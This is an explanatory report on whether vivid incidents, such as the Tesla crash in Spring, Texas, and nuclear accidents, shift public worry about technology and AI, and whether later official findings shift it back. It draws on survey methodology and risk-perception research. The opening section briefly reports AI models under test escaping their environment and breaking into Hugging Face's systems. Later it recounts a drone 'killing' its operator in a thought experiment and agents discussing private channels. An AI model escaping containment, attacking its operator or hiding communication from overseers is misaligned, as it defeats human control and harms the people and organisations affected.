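# How vivid incidents move opinion on AI risk, and whether later findings move it back

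## What does it mean for an incident to move opinion on AI risk?

Public opinion about the risks of automated systems, including AI, forms partly around particular accidents. An incident is salient if it is vivid and widely reported enough that people recall it when they judge a technology's risk. One example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Another is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News coverage starts within hours, but investigators need months or years to establish the cause, and their conclusion may differ from what people first read. Evidence on whether opinion then follows the investigators' conclusion is easy to misread unless "opinion" and "move" are clearly defined.

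A fatal crash in Texas shows how much the first account of an incident can differ from the last. On the night of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. Both men in the car died. Responders found one in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. A local constable said authorities were certain that no one had been driving, and his account is the main subject of the Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021). The article also reported that nobody yet knew whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, and that federal officials were investigating several other Tesla crashes that may have involved it.

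The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, took almost 22 months to finish its investigation, but it released much of the decisive evidence sooner. In a preliminary report on 10 May, 23 days after the crash, the NTSB (2021) described home security footage of the owner getting into the driver's seat. Its tests showed that Autosteer, one of the two functions Autopilot needs, was not available on that stretch of road. The agency told readers not to draw conclusions about the cause yet. In an update on 21 October, the NTSB (2021) reported, based on the steering wheel and the car's event data recorder, that the driver and passenger seats were both occupied at the time of the crash and that the car was traveling at 67 mph.

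The NTSB published its final report on 8 February 2023. Its case page, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, gives the probable cause as the driver's excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. Krisher (2023), in *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*, reported that the driver's seat was empty because the driver had apparently moved to the back after the impact. Shepardson and Jin of Reuters reported that the NTSB found no evidence that Autopilot was running, and that the early police statement had prompted widespread coverage.

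### Three things called opinion

Someone who followed the Spring story could have changed their mind about the technology, the crash or the law. These are different changes, but polls often use the same word for all three.

Worry about a technology is a general judgement of how dangerous it is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures it on a seven-point scale from AI as always an opportunity to AI as always a risk. Belief about what caused an event, such as whether anyone was at the wheel in the Spring crash, is a factual belief that can be right or wrong. Support for a policy is a view about what governments or companies should do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* measures this with a separate question on how far people agree that AI requires regulation, and has another on how predictable they think the consequences of AI are.

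A later finding bears directly only on the belief about the cause. Whether the other two change depends on what else supports them. A reader in 2023 could accept that a drunk driver caused the Spring crash and remain just as worried about Autopilot, because the NTSB had already said in 2020 that its design allowed drivers to stop paying attention. A policy view can also survive because the later finding supports the same policy for a different reason. After investigating the Spring crash, the NTSB called for advanced driver monitoring systems to guard against drunk and speeding drivers. Someone who wanted such monitoring in April 2021 because they thought the car had been driving itself would still have found support for it in the final report.

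Worry about AI may rise after an accident without increasing support for a law, because policy support also depends on other factors. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) modelled answers from a nationally representative German survey of 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought current policy was adequate.

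Sometimes one measure of opinion moves less than another only because it starts closer to its maximum. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public lecture at Harvard on the risk that AI could destroy humanity, where the organisers polled the audience before and after. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed to some degree that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and could not have gone much higher. The share who strongly agreed started lower and rose from 73% to 85%.

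### Three kinds of later finding

A later finding is a conclusion about an incident's cause or facts that comes after opinion has had time to form. In the Spring crash, for example, the later finding exonerated the system, or at least the part of it that the public had suspected. That exoneration did not extend to the fire, which began in the front of the car's battery case. The NTSB listed better guidance for firefighters on such fires among the lessons of the crash.

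A finding can also count against the system by tracing harm to its design or to the people responsible for it. Such findings rarely assign all the blame to one cause. In its report on crashes involving partial driving automation, the NTSB (2026) named alcohol-impaired driving as a safety issue, along with deficiencies in how Ford had implemented its system, the limits of driver monitoring and insufficient federal oversight. A reader who had blamed such crashes only on drunk drivers would have reason to think worse of the automation.

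Finally, a finding may show that the event never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, chief of AI test and operations at the US Air Force, told a conference in Britain about an apparently simulated test in which an AI-powered drone "killed" its operator. The story spread widely online. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the host society then added a notice saying Hamilton had misspoken and the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment. In early 2026, screenshots went viral of AI agents discussing private channels of communication on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher had traced two of the three most viral screenshots to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

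A reader who hears of an exonerating finding should become less worried, though still more worried than before the incident. A finding that makes the incident look worse should raise worry further. A reader who learns that the event never happened should return to their original level of worry, except for any change the drone story justifies as an argument.

Many incidents go a long time without any finding. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a person inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) records, as preliminary information, that the driver had engaged the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. The cause has not yet been determined.

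### What opinion can do afterwards

After an incident, worry about AI may rise and then fade, rise and stay high, or not change. Opinion may also split, with opposed groups interpreting the same event in opposite ways. The Katy crash could cause such a split because critics of Tesla can point out that the system was engaged, defenders can point out that the driver overrode it, and both would be reading the same preliminary finding correctly.

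When worry spikes after an incident and then fades, the fading does not show that a correction calmed people down. Suppose worry about driver assistance had jumped in April 2021 and returned to its old level by the end of that year. The final report could not have caused the drop, since it appeared more than a year later. The preliminary report in May could have, but forgetting or the arrival of other news would produce the same decline.

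To tell whether worry fell because people forgot the crash or because they learned of the later findings, researchers can ask people what caused it and see whether worry fell only among those who know the revised answer. They can also look at incidents where the later finding made matters worse. Worry should then rise again if people follow the findings, but still fall if they are forgetting. A study limited to systems that were later cleared doesn't allow this comparison, because people who follow the evidence and people who have lost interest would both worry less.

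A lasting shift is ambiguous too, because people may have heard the later finding and rejected it, or never heard it, or a newer incident may have kept them worried. An unchanged total can also hide opposite shifts, as when one person in ten becomes more worried and another one in ten becomes less worried.

### Repeated polls and sampling error

The most common evidence is the repeated cross-section, a poll that asks a new sample the same question each time. It shows well how opinion shifts across a whole population, provided the wording stays fixed. Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, quote an old rule that the "way to measure change is not to change the measure". Repeated cross-sections can also capture people who have newly joined a population better than other designs.

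Comparing polls of two different groups doesn't show how any one person's opinion changed, and the difference between the polls includes the effects of everything that happened between them. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares a Swiss sample of 1,514 people from early 2022 with another of 1,488 people from the summer of 2023. A gap of 17 months works for studying a boom, but it would be nearly useless for studying a single accident within that period, because nobody could separate the accident's effect from the others.

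Chance alone also makes two samples differ. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and answers near 50%, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.58 percentage points. The usual margin of error is 1.96 times this, about 3.1 points. A second, independent poll of 1,000 has its own chance error. The squares of the two standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference between the polls is √(1.58² + 1.58²), or about 2.24 points, and its margin of error is about 4.4 points. If opinion had not changed, chance would still produce a larger gap than that in about one pair of polls in twenty.

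A rise in worry from 48% to 52% after an accident is therefore within sampling error, as is any smaller change. Opinion may still have moved, because polls of this size can't reliably detect a real change of two points. Each poll would need about 4,800 people to bring the margin of error on the change down to two points.

In practice the threshold is usually higher. Pollsters weight their data to make up for people who are hard to reach, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that this widens the margin. If weighting raised the variance by half, 4.4 points would become 5.4. The gap between two answers, such as "more worried" minus "less worried", is noisier still. In Pew's example, a candidate's lead grows by three points between two polls, but the margin on that change is about eight. Opposite readings of an incident are also hard to detect, because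 the groups being compared are smaller. If each poll of 1,000 is split into two camps of 500, a camp must move by more than 6.2 points before the change stands out. Pew advises looking for a trend across a number of polls.

### Panels, interrupted surveys and experiments

A panel study questions the same people more than once, so it can show whose answers changed. (Polling firms also draw samples from online "panels", but a survey that uses one may question each person only once.) Election polls typically find about 5% of voters undecided at any moment, and Hillygus and Snell point out that panels show it is not always the same 5%. A panel also needs fewer people to detect a change, because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's answers in the two waves correlate at 0.6, the margin of error on a change is about 2.8 points with 1,000 respondents, compared with 4.4 points for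 two separate samples of that size.

Panels also guard against mistaking an existing difference between groups for the effect of an event. *Panel Surveys* (Lipps, 2021) illustrates this with invented figures for wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10. People who have lost their jobs score two points below people in work, so a single survey suggests that unemployment lowers wellbeing by two points. Following the same people over time shows that they were already one point lower before they lost their jobs. Comparing people who have heard of a crash with people who have not can mislead in the same way, because those who follow such news may have been more worried to begin with.

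A drawback of panels is that people drop out. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports a three-wave panel on consumer confidence that had 1,999 respondents in late September 2026, 1,399 four weeks later and 1,036 four weeks after that. Nearly half had left within eight weeks, while the final report on Spring took almost 22 months. Lipps adds that people whose circumstances change are more likely to drop out, so a panel may miss some of the changes it is meant to measure. Repeated questioning can also alter the answers, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. This may be a minor problem. Pew Research Center found no evidence that conditioning had biased its own panel's figures on news consumption, partisanship or voting, though membership did slightly raise voter registration.

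Asking people afterwards whether an accident changed their view may be cheaper than running a panel, but the answers depend on their memory of what they used to think. Lipps warns that recall error usually makes such answers unreliable.

Sometimes an event happens while a survey is under way. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain how researchers can estimate its effect by comparing people who answered before the event with those who answered after. If the timing of each interview is unrelated to a person's views, the event divides respondents almost at random. Their example is the terrorist attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015, which happened during fieldwork for the European Social Survey.

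The timing of interviews is seldom random. In 18 of the 21 countries in that survey, people who took more attempts to reach were interviewed later, so the "after" group included more hard-to-reach people. Respondents who were older or out of work tended to be interviewed early. Other events may also happen in the same days. The design also cannot separate the effect of an event from the effect of reactions to it. For Spring, it would have measured the combined effect of the crash and the constable's mistaken statement. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* tested the method on surveys from 40 countries, using over 45 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. The standard analysis gave false positives at more than double the expected 5% rate.

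Even a clean result of this kind covers only the days around the event, before any later finding exists. Researchers could in principle make the same comparison around the finding's release. But Muñoz and colleagues caution that the comparison breaks down when many people in the "after" group never heard the news. This is more likely with an agency's report than with a fatal fire.

In a survey experiment, researchers supply the information themselves. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes one in which participants answered questions about AI, read a briefing packet, and answered again. One set of packets focused on the risks of AI, to check that a single reading session could shift views at all. Without that check, a result of no change might mean only that the method was not sensitive enough. For Spring, an experimenter could give everyone the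 constable's account, add the NTSB's conclusion for a random half, and compare the two halves. Because the split is random, a difference larger than sampling error would come from reading the conclusion.

The Harvard lecture had before-and-after answers from 89 people but no comparison group that missed the talk. The audience had also chosen to come, and 57% of them already put the risk at 40% or higher before the talk began.

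In an experiment, participants read what they are given, usually in one sitting, with no competing stories and no months between the news of the incident and the later finding. The experiment can estimate how the NTSB's conclusion affects people who read it, but not what share of the public would read it outside the experiment.

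## Why does one vivid accident weigh so heavily?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why one vivid accident can change how people see a whole technology. Psychologists have studied memory, trust and what an accident seems to reveal, while others have studied how news travels between people and institutions. Their explanations mostly predict the same reaction in the first days after an accident, but different reactions when investigators revise their account of the cause.

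### Ease of recall

The best-known explanation is the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is from how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) set out the idea with ten small studies, none about danger. In one, 152 people judged whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often first or third in English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

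A second study came closer to the way news works. People heard a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 others. Of 99 listeners asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly picked the one with the famous names. Fame had made those names easier to remember, and heavy news coverage could do the same for a rare kind of accident.

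Tversky and Kahneman considered the availability heuristic useful in general, because common events are usually easier to remember. They offered only an everyday observation about accidents, that many readers must have experienced a "temporary rise" in how likely a crash seemed after seeing an overturned car by the road.

Five years later, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues published the classic evidence on real dangers in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They asked 74 people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. For scale, they told one group that car accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. They also counted the deaths that a local daily newspaper reported. Some results for the group given the car-accident figure are below. The average is a geometric mean, so a few wild guesses don't dominate it.

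| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

These numbers contain two separate errors. People generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, and they also estimated some causes higher or lower than that pattern predicted. The average estimate for homicide, for example, was less than half the true figure but about twice what the pattern predicted for a cause that common. When Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants about the likely sources of bias and asked them to avoid it, the estimates did not improve.

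The study is weaker evidence that sensational news distorts people's sense of danger than its fame suggests, though writers on risk have long cited it as proof. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed out that the 1978 paper never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes of death differently. He ran the test on the original data and on two later datasets, from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. He ranked the causes by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates, and compared the rankings.

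Media coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people's estimates did so only in the 1978 data. Pooling all three, Pachur found the results about seven times more probable if drama had no effect on the estimates than if it did. The number of cases people knew of in their own social circles predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. He concluded that people consider where a memory came from rather than counting every example they can remember.

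Pachur's result seriously limits the simple version of the heuristic, but it concerns only estimates of frequency. Pachur allows that news may still affect how risky something feels. The result may also apply poorly to new technologies. Few people have a friend who was hurt by a self-driving car or an AI agent, so the news may be nearly all they have to go on.

In the simple version, a change in the reported cause should matter little, because the crash in Spring, Texas, is about as easy to remember with a drunk driver as with no driver. Worry should fade as the memory does, whether or not anyone publishes a report, and a report that clears the system might even raise worry briefly by reminding people of the crash. Fictional incidents should raise worry too. Tversky and Kahneman's other everyday example was a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war. They thought many viewers would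 then find such a war more likely, even though they know the film is fiction. In Pachur's version, by contrast, people consider the source of a memory, so they should discount a story once they learn that somebody made it up.

People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine what would lead to it, and Tversky and Kahneman noted that a compelling scenario makes others harder to think of. If so, the first explanation of a crash would persist even among people who had read the second. This resembles the continued influence effect, in which a claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after it has been corrected.

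Vivid events can narrow people's worries as well as increase them. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing land on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth planning for. An AI incident could likewise make people expect similar incidents but leave them unprepared for larger or different ones.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

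Ease of recall does not explain why some accidents with few victims alarm people more than others with many. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 study, brought together a different line of work in *Perception of risk* (1987). In this work, known as the psychometric approach, people rate many hazards on many scales, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether people can control the danger and whether it could kill many at once. Because the ratings overlap heavily, researchers use a statistical technique called factor analysis to reduce them to a few underlying dimensions.

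*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes two recurring dimensions of perceived risk, which are dread and how unfamiliar or poorly understood the risk seems. Nuclear reactors and radioactive waste scored high on both. Commercial aviation and coal mining were dreaded but well understood, microwave ovens were poorly understood but not dreaded, and bicycles scored low on both. Dread mattered most for policy. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

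This led the researchers to the idea of signal value, which is how much people think an accident reveals about future dangers, apart from the harm it did. They had in mind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but had enormous consequences for the industry.

To test the idea, they asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Some had familiar causes, such as a bus skidding on ice. Others pointed to a wider problem, such as a crash caused by a badly designed steering system in a new car model. The women's ratings of grief and suffering depended on the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, how widely the media should report the accident and how much effort should go into preventing another depended on how informative the accident was, not on how many people died.

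In a second study, 78 students considered an accident that killed one or two people in each of 30 fields of activity, and rated how far it would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents. Across the 30 hazards, these ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unfamiliarity and 0.92 with the two combined. The squares of the two separate correlations add up to roughly the square of the combined one (0.58² + 0.71² ≈ 0.84, and 0.92² ≈ 0.85), as they would if dread and unfamiliarity were independent, so each seems to contribute something the other does not.

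The correlation of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because it describes ratings averaged over 78 students, which removes most of the disagreement among them. When Slovic and colleagues went back to ratings by 95 laypeople and compared individuals instead of hazards, most of the relationships weakened or disappeared. Desire for risk reduction correlated at 0.81 with perceived risk across hazards, but at an average of only 0.43 across people judging the same hazard. For six of the nine risk characteristics, including how voluntary the exposure is, there was essentially no correlation across people. Inconsistent use of the rating scales probably explains part of the drop. Even so, the theory is much better at explaining why people fear reactors more than bicycles than at explaining why one person fears reactors more than a neighbour does. The students in the second study also may not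 have rated signal value separately. Their ratings of it correlated at 0.94 with their ratings of how serious an accident would be, so both may have measured a single general impression.

Signal value depends on the cause, so this theory predicts the opposite of simple availability. In the Spring crash, the first account resembled the faulty steering system, because a crash with nobody at the wheel is evidence about every car with the same software. The final account resembled the bus on ice, so anyone who learned of the change should have become less worried about the software. A finding that traced a crash to a design flaw should increase worry, and a finding that the event never happened should remove the signal.

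Unfamiliarity complicates this, because worry may be highest while the investigation is still open and nobody can explain the accident. A damning report adds dread but also removes some of the mystery, and the theory does not predict which effect is larger. The studies also did not directly test how people revise their views. Each participant read a fixed description of each accident, and none later learned of a different cause.

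Worry can also spread to other systems of the same kind, an effect called spillover. Slovic and colleagues report an idea from the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky that similarity guides the spread. After someone poisoned packages of the painkiller Tylenol, people became afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of foods, though foods were just as easy to tamper with. If resemblance drives spillover, a later finding about one company's product may do little to ease worry about competitors' products, since they still look alike.

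### Why lost trust is hard to regain

An accident may also change what people think of whoever runs the technology. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. His evidence came from students who read 45 invented news events about a nuclear plant near their homes and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials hiding a safety problem, had much larger effects than good news, such as a year without reported problems. The good news that raised trust most was a new local board with legal power to shut the plant.

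Slovic gave several reasons for the imbalance. An accident is a definite event that people notice, whereas safe operation is mostly a long stretch in which nothing happens. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. And people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

Later studies tested whether the news itself was responsible or the opinions people already held. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after hearing news about it, whether the news was good or bad. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people did.

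That raises a problem for any study done where most people are already hostile. If opponents believe bad news more readily, it will appear more powerful on average even if it isn't inherently so. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, tried to separate the two explanations with a survey of 396 people in Britain, where opinion leaned against genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect overall, as in Slovic's study. But people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events to fit them, which largely supports the idea that prior attitudes explain the difference. Among people in between, bad news still had more effect.

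The asymmetry therefore seems real for the undecided but much less general than Slovic's result implied. The kind of news may matter too. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, predicted a smaller asymmetry for general policy statements than for concrete events, which include accidents. Slovic's method has another weakness because students predicted their reactions to imaginary news, which may differ from their reactions to real news.

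If the asymmetry holds, a finding that clears a system should win back only part of the trust that the first reports destroyed. Unlike signal value, the asymmetry predicts that some distrust would remain even in a reader who fully accepted the new cause. An unfavourable finding should also do more damage than a favourable one of the same size repairs. When the event turns out never to have happened, the effect depends on whom people blame. They may trust the company again, or they may just trust the police or the press less for having spread the story.

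If prior attitudes matter more, the average change in opinion hides differences between groups. People who already trusted the company would accept a report that cleared it, and those who distrusted it would suspect the investigators. Undecided people would keep some of the distrust the accident caused. Testing this would require a panel survey that began before the accident.

### How groups enlarge or shrink a risk

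The explanations so far have treated people as if each of them reacted alone. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1982 that psychometric research ignored the social processes that decide which risks a society fears. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to join the two approaches in one framework, to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects. They call the process by which media, groups and institutions increase or reduce the perceived risk of an event social amplification.

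The process starts when someone describes what happened. In the Spring crash, that was largely the constable who said nobody had been driving. The account then passes through what Kasperson and colleagues call stations, which include reporters, government agencies, campaign groups, scientists and friends. People at each station keep some details, drop others, interpret what is left according to their own values, and pass on the result. Heavy coverage, open disagreement among experts and dramatic language all tend to strengthen the reaction.

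Customers then stop buying, victims sue, legislators propose rules and investors sell. These effects can spread from the company to its industry and then to other technologies. They also make news, which sends new information back through the same stations. A station can also weaken a signal. Radon gas in homes, for example, is a risk that experts consider serious and the public largely ignores.

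The main criticism is that researchers usually identify amplification only after the fact. They can say that the stations amplified an incident if worry rises and weakened it if worry stays flat, so the framework doesn't predict either outcome. The word "amplification" also implies a true level of risk to compare with. Experts can estimate that level for radon, at least roughly, but they disagree enormously about the risks of advanced AI, so nobody can say how much of the public's worry about AI is excessive.

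A proper test would measure coverage first, use it to predict the change in opinion, and then check the prediction. Evidence of that kind is mixed. Pachur's comparison covers one step, from coverage to people's estimates, which mostly did not follow the media's emphasis on dramatic deaths. He also cites two studies of how risky hazards feel. In one, differences between American and Hungarian respondents matched differences in their countries' news coverage. In the other, which followed changes over time, coverage and perceived risk were unrelated.

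The framework implies that later findings must pass through all the stations again. An official report on a two-year-old crash has no fire and no mystery, so editors may give it a paragraph. Most of the public would then keep the first account because they never heard the second. A finding that exposes a cover-up should spread much further because it is a new drama.

Some consequences would also outlast the correction, because a new account of the cause does not bring back a cancelled product or repeal a law. A retraction can occasionally be striking enough to make headlines too, as when the story of the AI drone that "killed" its operator turned out to describe a thought experiment.

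### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes availability cascades, in which talk about a danger makes it easier to call to mind and so more believable, which leads to more talk. People who know little about the danger take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. People who have doubts keep quiet, because dismissing a danger that worries everyone else can make them look callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, journalists, companies and politicians who set off a cascade on purpose. One of their cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a buried chemical dump, where they argue that alarm grew well beyond the evidence of harm.

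A cascade can start from very little information. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each person has one private hint about it that is right 60% of the time. A hint of danger is then 1.5 times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe (0.6/0.4). People speak in turn after hearing everyone before them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own hint. The first two people get hints of danger and say so. The third gets a hint of safety. The first two statements put the odds of danger at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, and the third person's hint lowers them to 1.5 to 1. The third person therefore also says "dangerous", as does everyone after that, whatever their own hint, so a thousand people could agree on the basis of two weak hints.

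Like amplification, cascades are easiest to see in hindsight. Kuran and Sunstein chose well-known scares, which reveal little about how often a similar start comes to nothing. Agreement doesn't prove a cascade, since a thousand people who watched the same video might reach the same conclusion independently. Distinguishing a cascade from independent agreement requires a record of what people privately thought before hearing from others, and few surveys have one. A cascade also doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, because true warnings can spread in the same way.

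The calculation also shows how a later finding could end a cascade. Suppose investigators report that the technology is safe, and such reports are right 80% of the time. The report is four times as likely if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous, so odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of danger become about 1.8 to 1 in favour of safety. Opinion would reverse at once rather than gradually. The report would also give people who privately doubted the danger a respectable reason to say so.

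That result depends on people realising that most of those they hear are repeating others. If they treat every statement as fresh evidence, ten statements of danger raise the odds to about 58 to 1, and the same report lowers them only to about 14 to 1. People then still believe the first account, even though they have all read the report and think it fairly reliable.

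## How long did nuclear accidents and car-defect scares hold opinion?

Three nuclear accidents and two scares about car electronics are among the few incidents with records long enough to show whether opinion recovers, and why. Pollsters were already asking Americans about nuclear power before the first of these accidents, and used-car prices track what buyers think of a model over time. In each case investigators published conclusions months or years after the first reports, so it is possible to check whether any recovery came before or after the findings.

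### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many residents left the area, and for several days nobody could say how bad the accident would get. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, reviewed more than forty polls from the ten months that followed. In three early national polls, 50% to 75% of respondents, depending on the wording, rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence, and so treated it as a sign of wider risk.

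The polling firm Harris had been asking since 1975 whether people favoured building more nuclear plants, and its polls give the clearest record of what happened next.

| Time of poll | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

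Most of the lost lead returned within five months, before the official inquiry had reported. Resources linked this recovery to the fading news coverage of the accident, which had apparently harmed nobody. Oil shortages may also have contributed, as American drivers were queuing for petrol that summer. The polls suggested that most people preferred nuclear power only when the alternative was expensive imported oil.

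President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, published in late October, concluded that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on anyone's physical health, and that the main health effect had been mental stress. The findings on the plant and its regulator were much less reassuring. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which the US Congress's audit office reviewed eight investigations, found that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment failure and poor design, training and procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of these deficiencies for some time.

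Supporters lost their lead around the time the Kemeny report appeared. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance could change such a lead by roughly eight points, so the difference between August and January may mean nothing. A swing from 19 points ahead to behind is too large to attribute to chance, but it doesn't prove that people had absorbed the findings. The swing could also have come from the criticism of the regulator, or from the accident's return to the front pages, as the simple version of the availability heuristic predicts. No later poll included a question about how serious people now thought the accident had been, so nobody knows whether they absorbed the health conclusion.

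Other answers changed much less than the one about building plants. Harris asked in October 1978, and again in the week after the accident, how safe nuclear plants were. The share answering "not so safe" rose two points, to 30%. The share answering "very safe" fell five points, but more people chose "somewhat safe", and the two safe answers together rose from 64% to 67%. Opposition to having a plant in one's own community was 56% in October 1978 and almost unchanged in a poll shortly after the accident. Across twelve questions about building more plants, opposition varied by as much as 40 points depending on how much assurance of safety the wording offered.

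Some of the damage to nuclear power predates the Three Mile Island accident. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa pointed out that nobody had ordered a new reactor in the United States since 1978, the year before the accident. Rosa, who had reviewed three decades of US polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, still thought the accident had a significant effect. He wrote that a large majority of Americans supported nuclear power before it, and that opinion was then ambivalent until the Chernobyl accident seven years later turned most people against the technology.

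### Chernobyl

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was far worse. That year, safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency relied on the Soviet account and mainly blamed the plant's operators. In 1992 they gave much more weight to defects in the reactor's design. This revision was arguably reassuring for the public in Western Europe and the United States, because operators can make mistakes at any plant, but no Western country generated electricity with reactors of that design.

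There is no sign that American opinion responded to the revised explanation. Rosa described the opposition that formed after Chernobyl as virtually unchanged up to the end of the 1990s, and cited a March 1999 poll in which 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. These polls can't separate opponents who had heard the revised explanation from those who never had, and the second group was probably much larger.

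Dutch researchers came closer to showing how individuals' opinions changed, because they questioned the same people repeatedly. Verplanken's *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) found that people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophic accident became more closely correlated with their attitudes to nuclear energy over time. This suggests that the accident not only lowered average support but also made support depend more on how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Statements about routine safety would not directly address that belief.

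*The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* followed 286 people through five surveys between December 1986 and October 1988. The average attitude stayed fairly steady, but individual attitudes were considerably less stable, which surveys of a new sample each time would have missed. Supporters were less stable than opponents and more ambivalent about risks and benefits. If that holds generally, the people who change their minds after an accident may be those whose support was never firm. The first survey took place almost eight months after the explosion, so the study can't show the initial effect on opinion or how much of it had already worn off.

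### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The first accounts described a natural disaster. In July 2012 a commission of the Japanese parliament concluded instead that the accident was man-made, because the operator and its regulators had failed to prepare for a foreseeable danger. Findings on radiation were more reassuring, as they had been at Three Mile Island.

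Within weeks of the Fukushima accident, the polling network WIN-Gallup International had surveyed people in 47 countries. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 of them. Support for nuclear energy fell from 51% to 46.5%. It fell in almost every country, by 1 point in Colombia and 19 in Iraq, and stayed level in Spain. They left out Japan, because it was the only country to have experienced the accident directly, and Morocco, where support had supposedly risen by 20 points.

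The 51% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from what people recalled after the accident. Interviewers asked people for their current view, then whether they had heard of the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and finally what they had thought before the earthquake. Latré and colleagues thought this order was more likely to exaggerate the change than to hide it.

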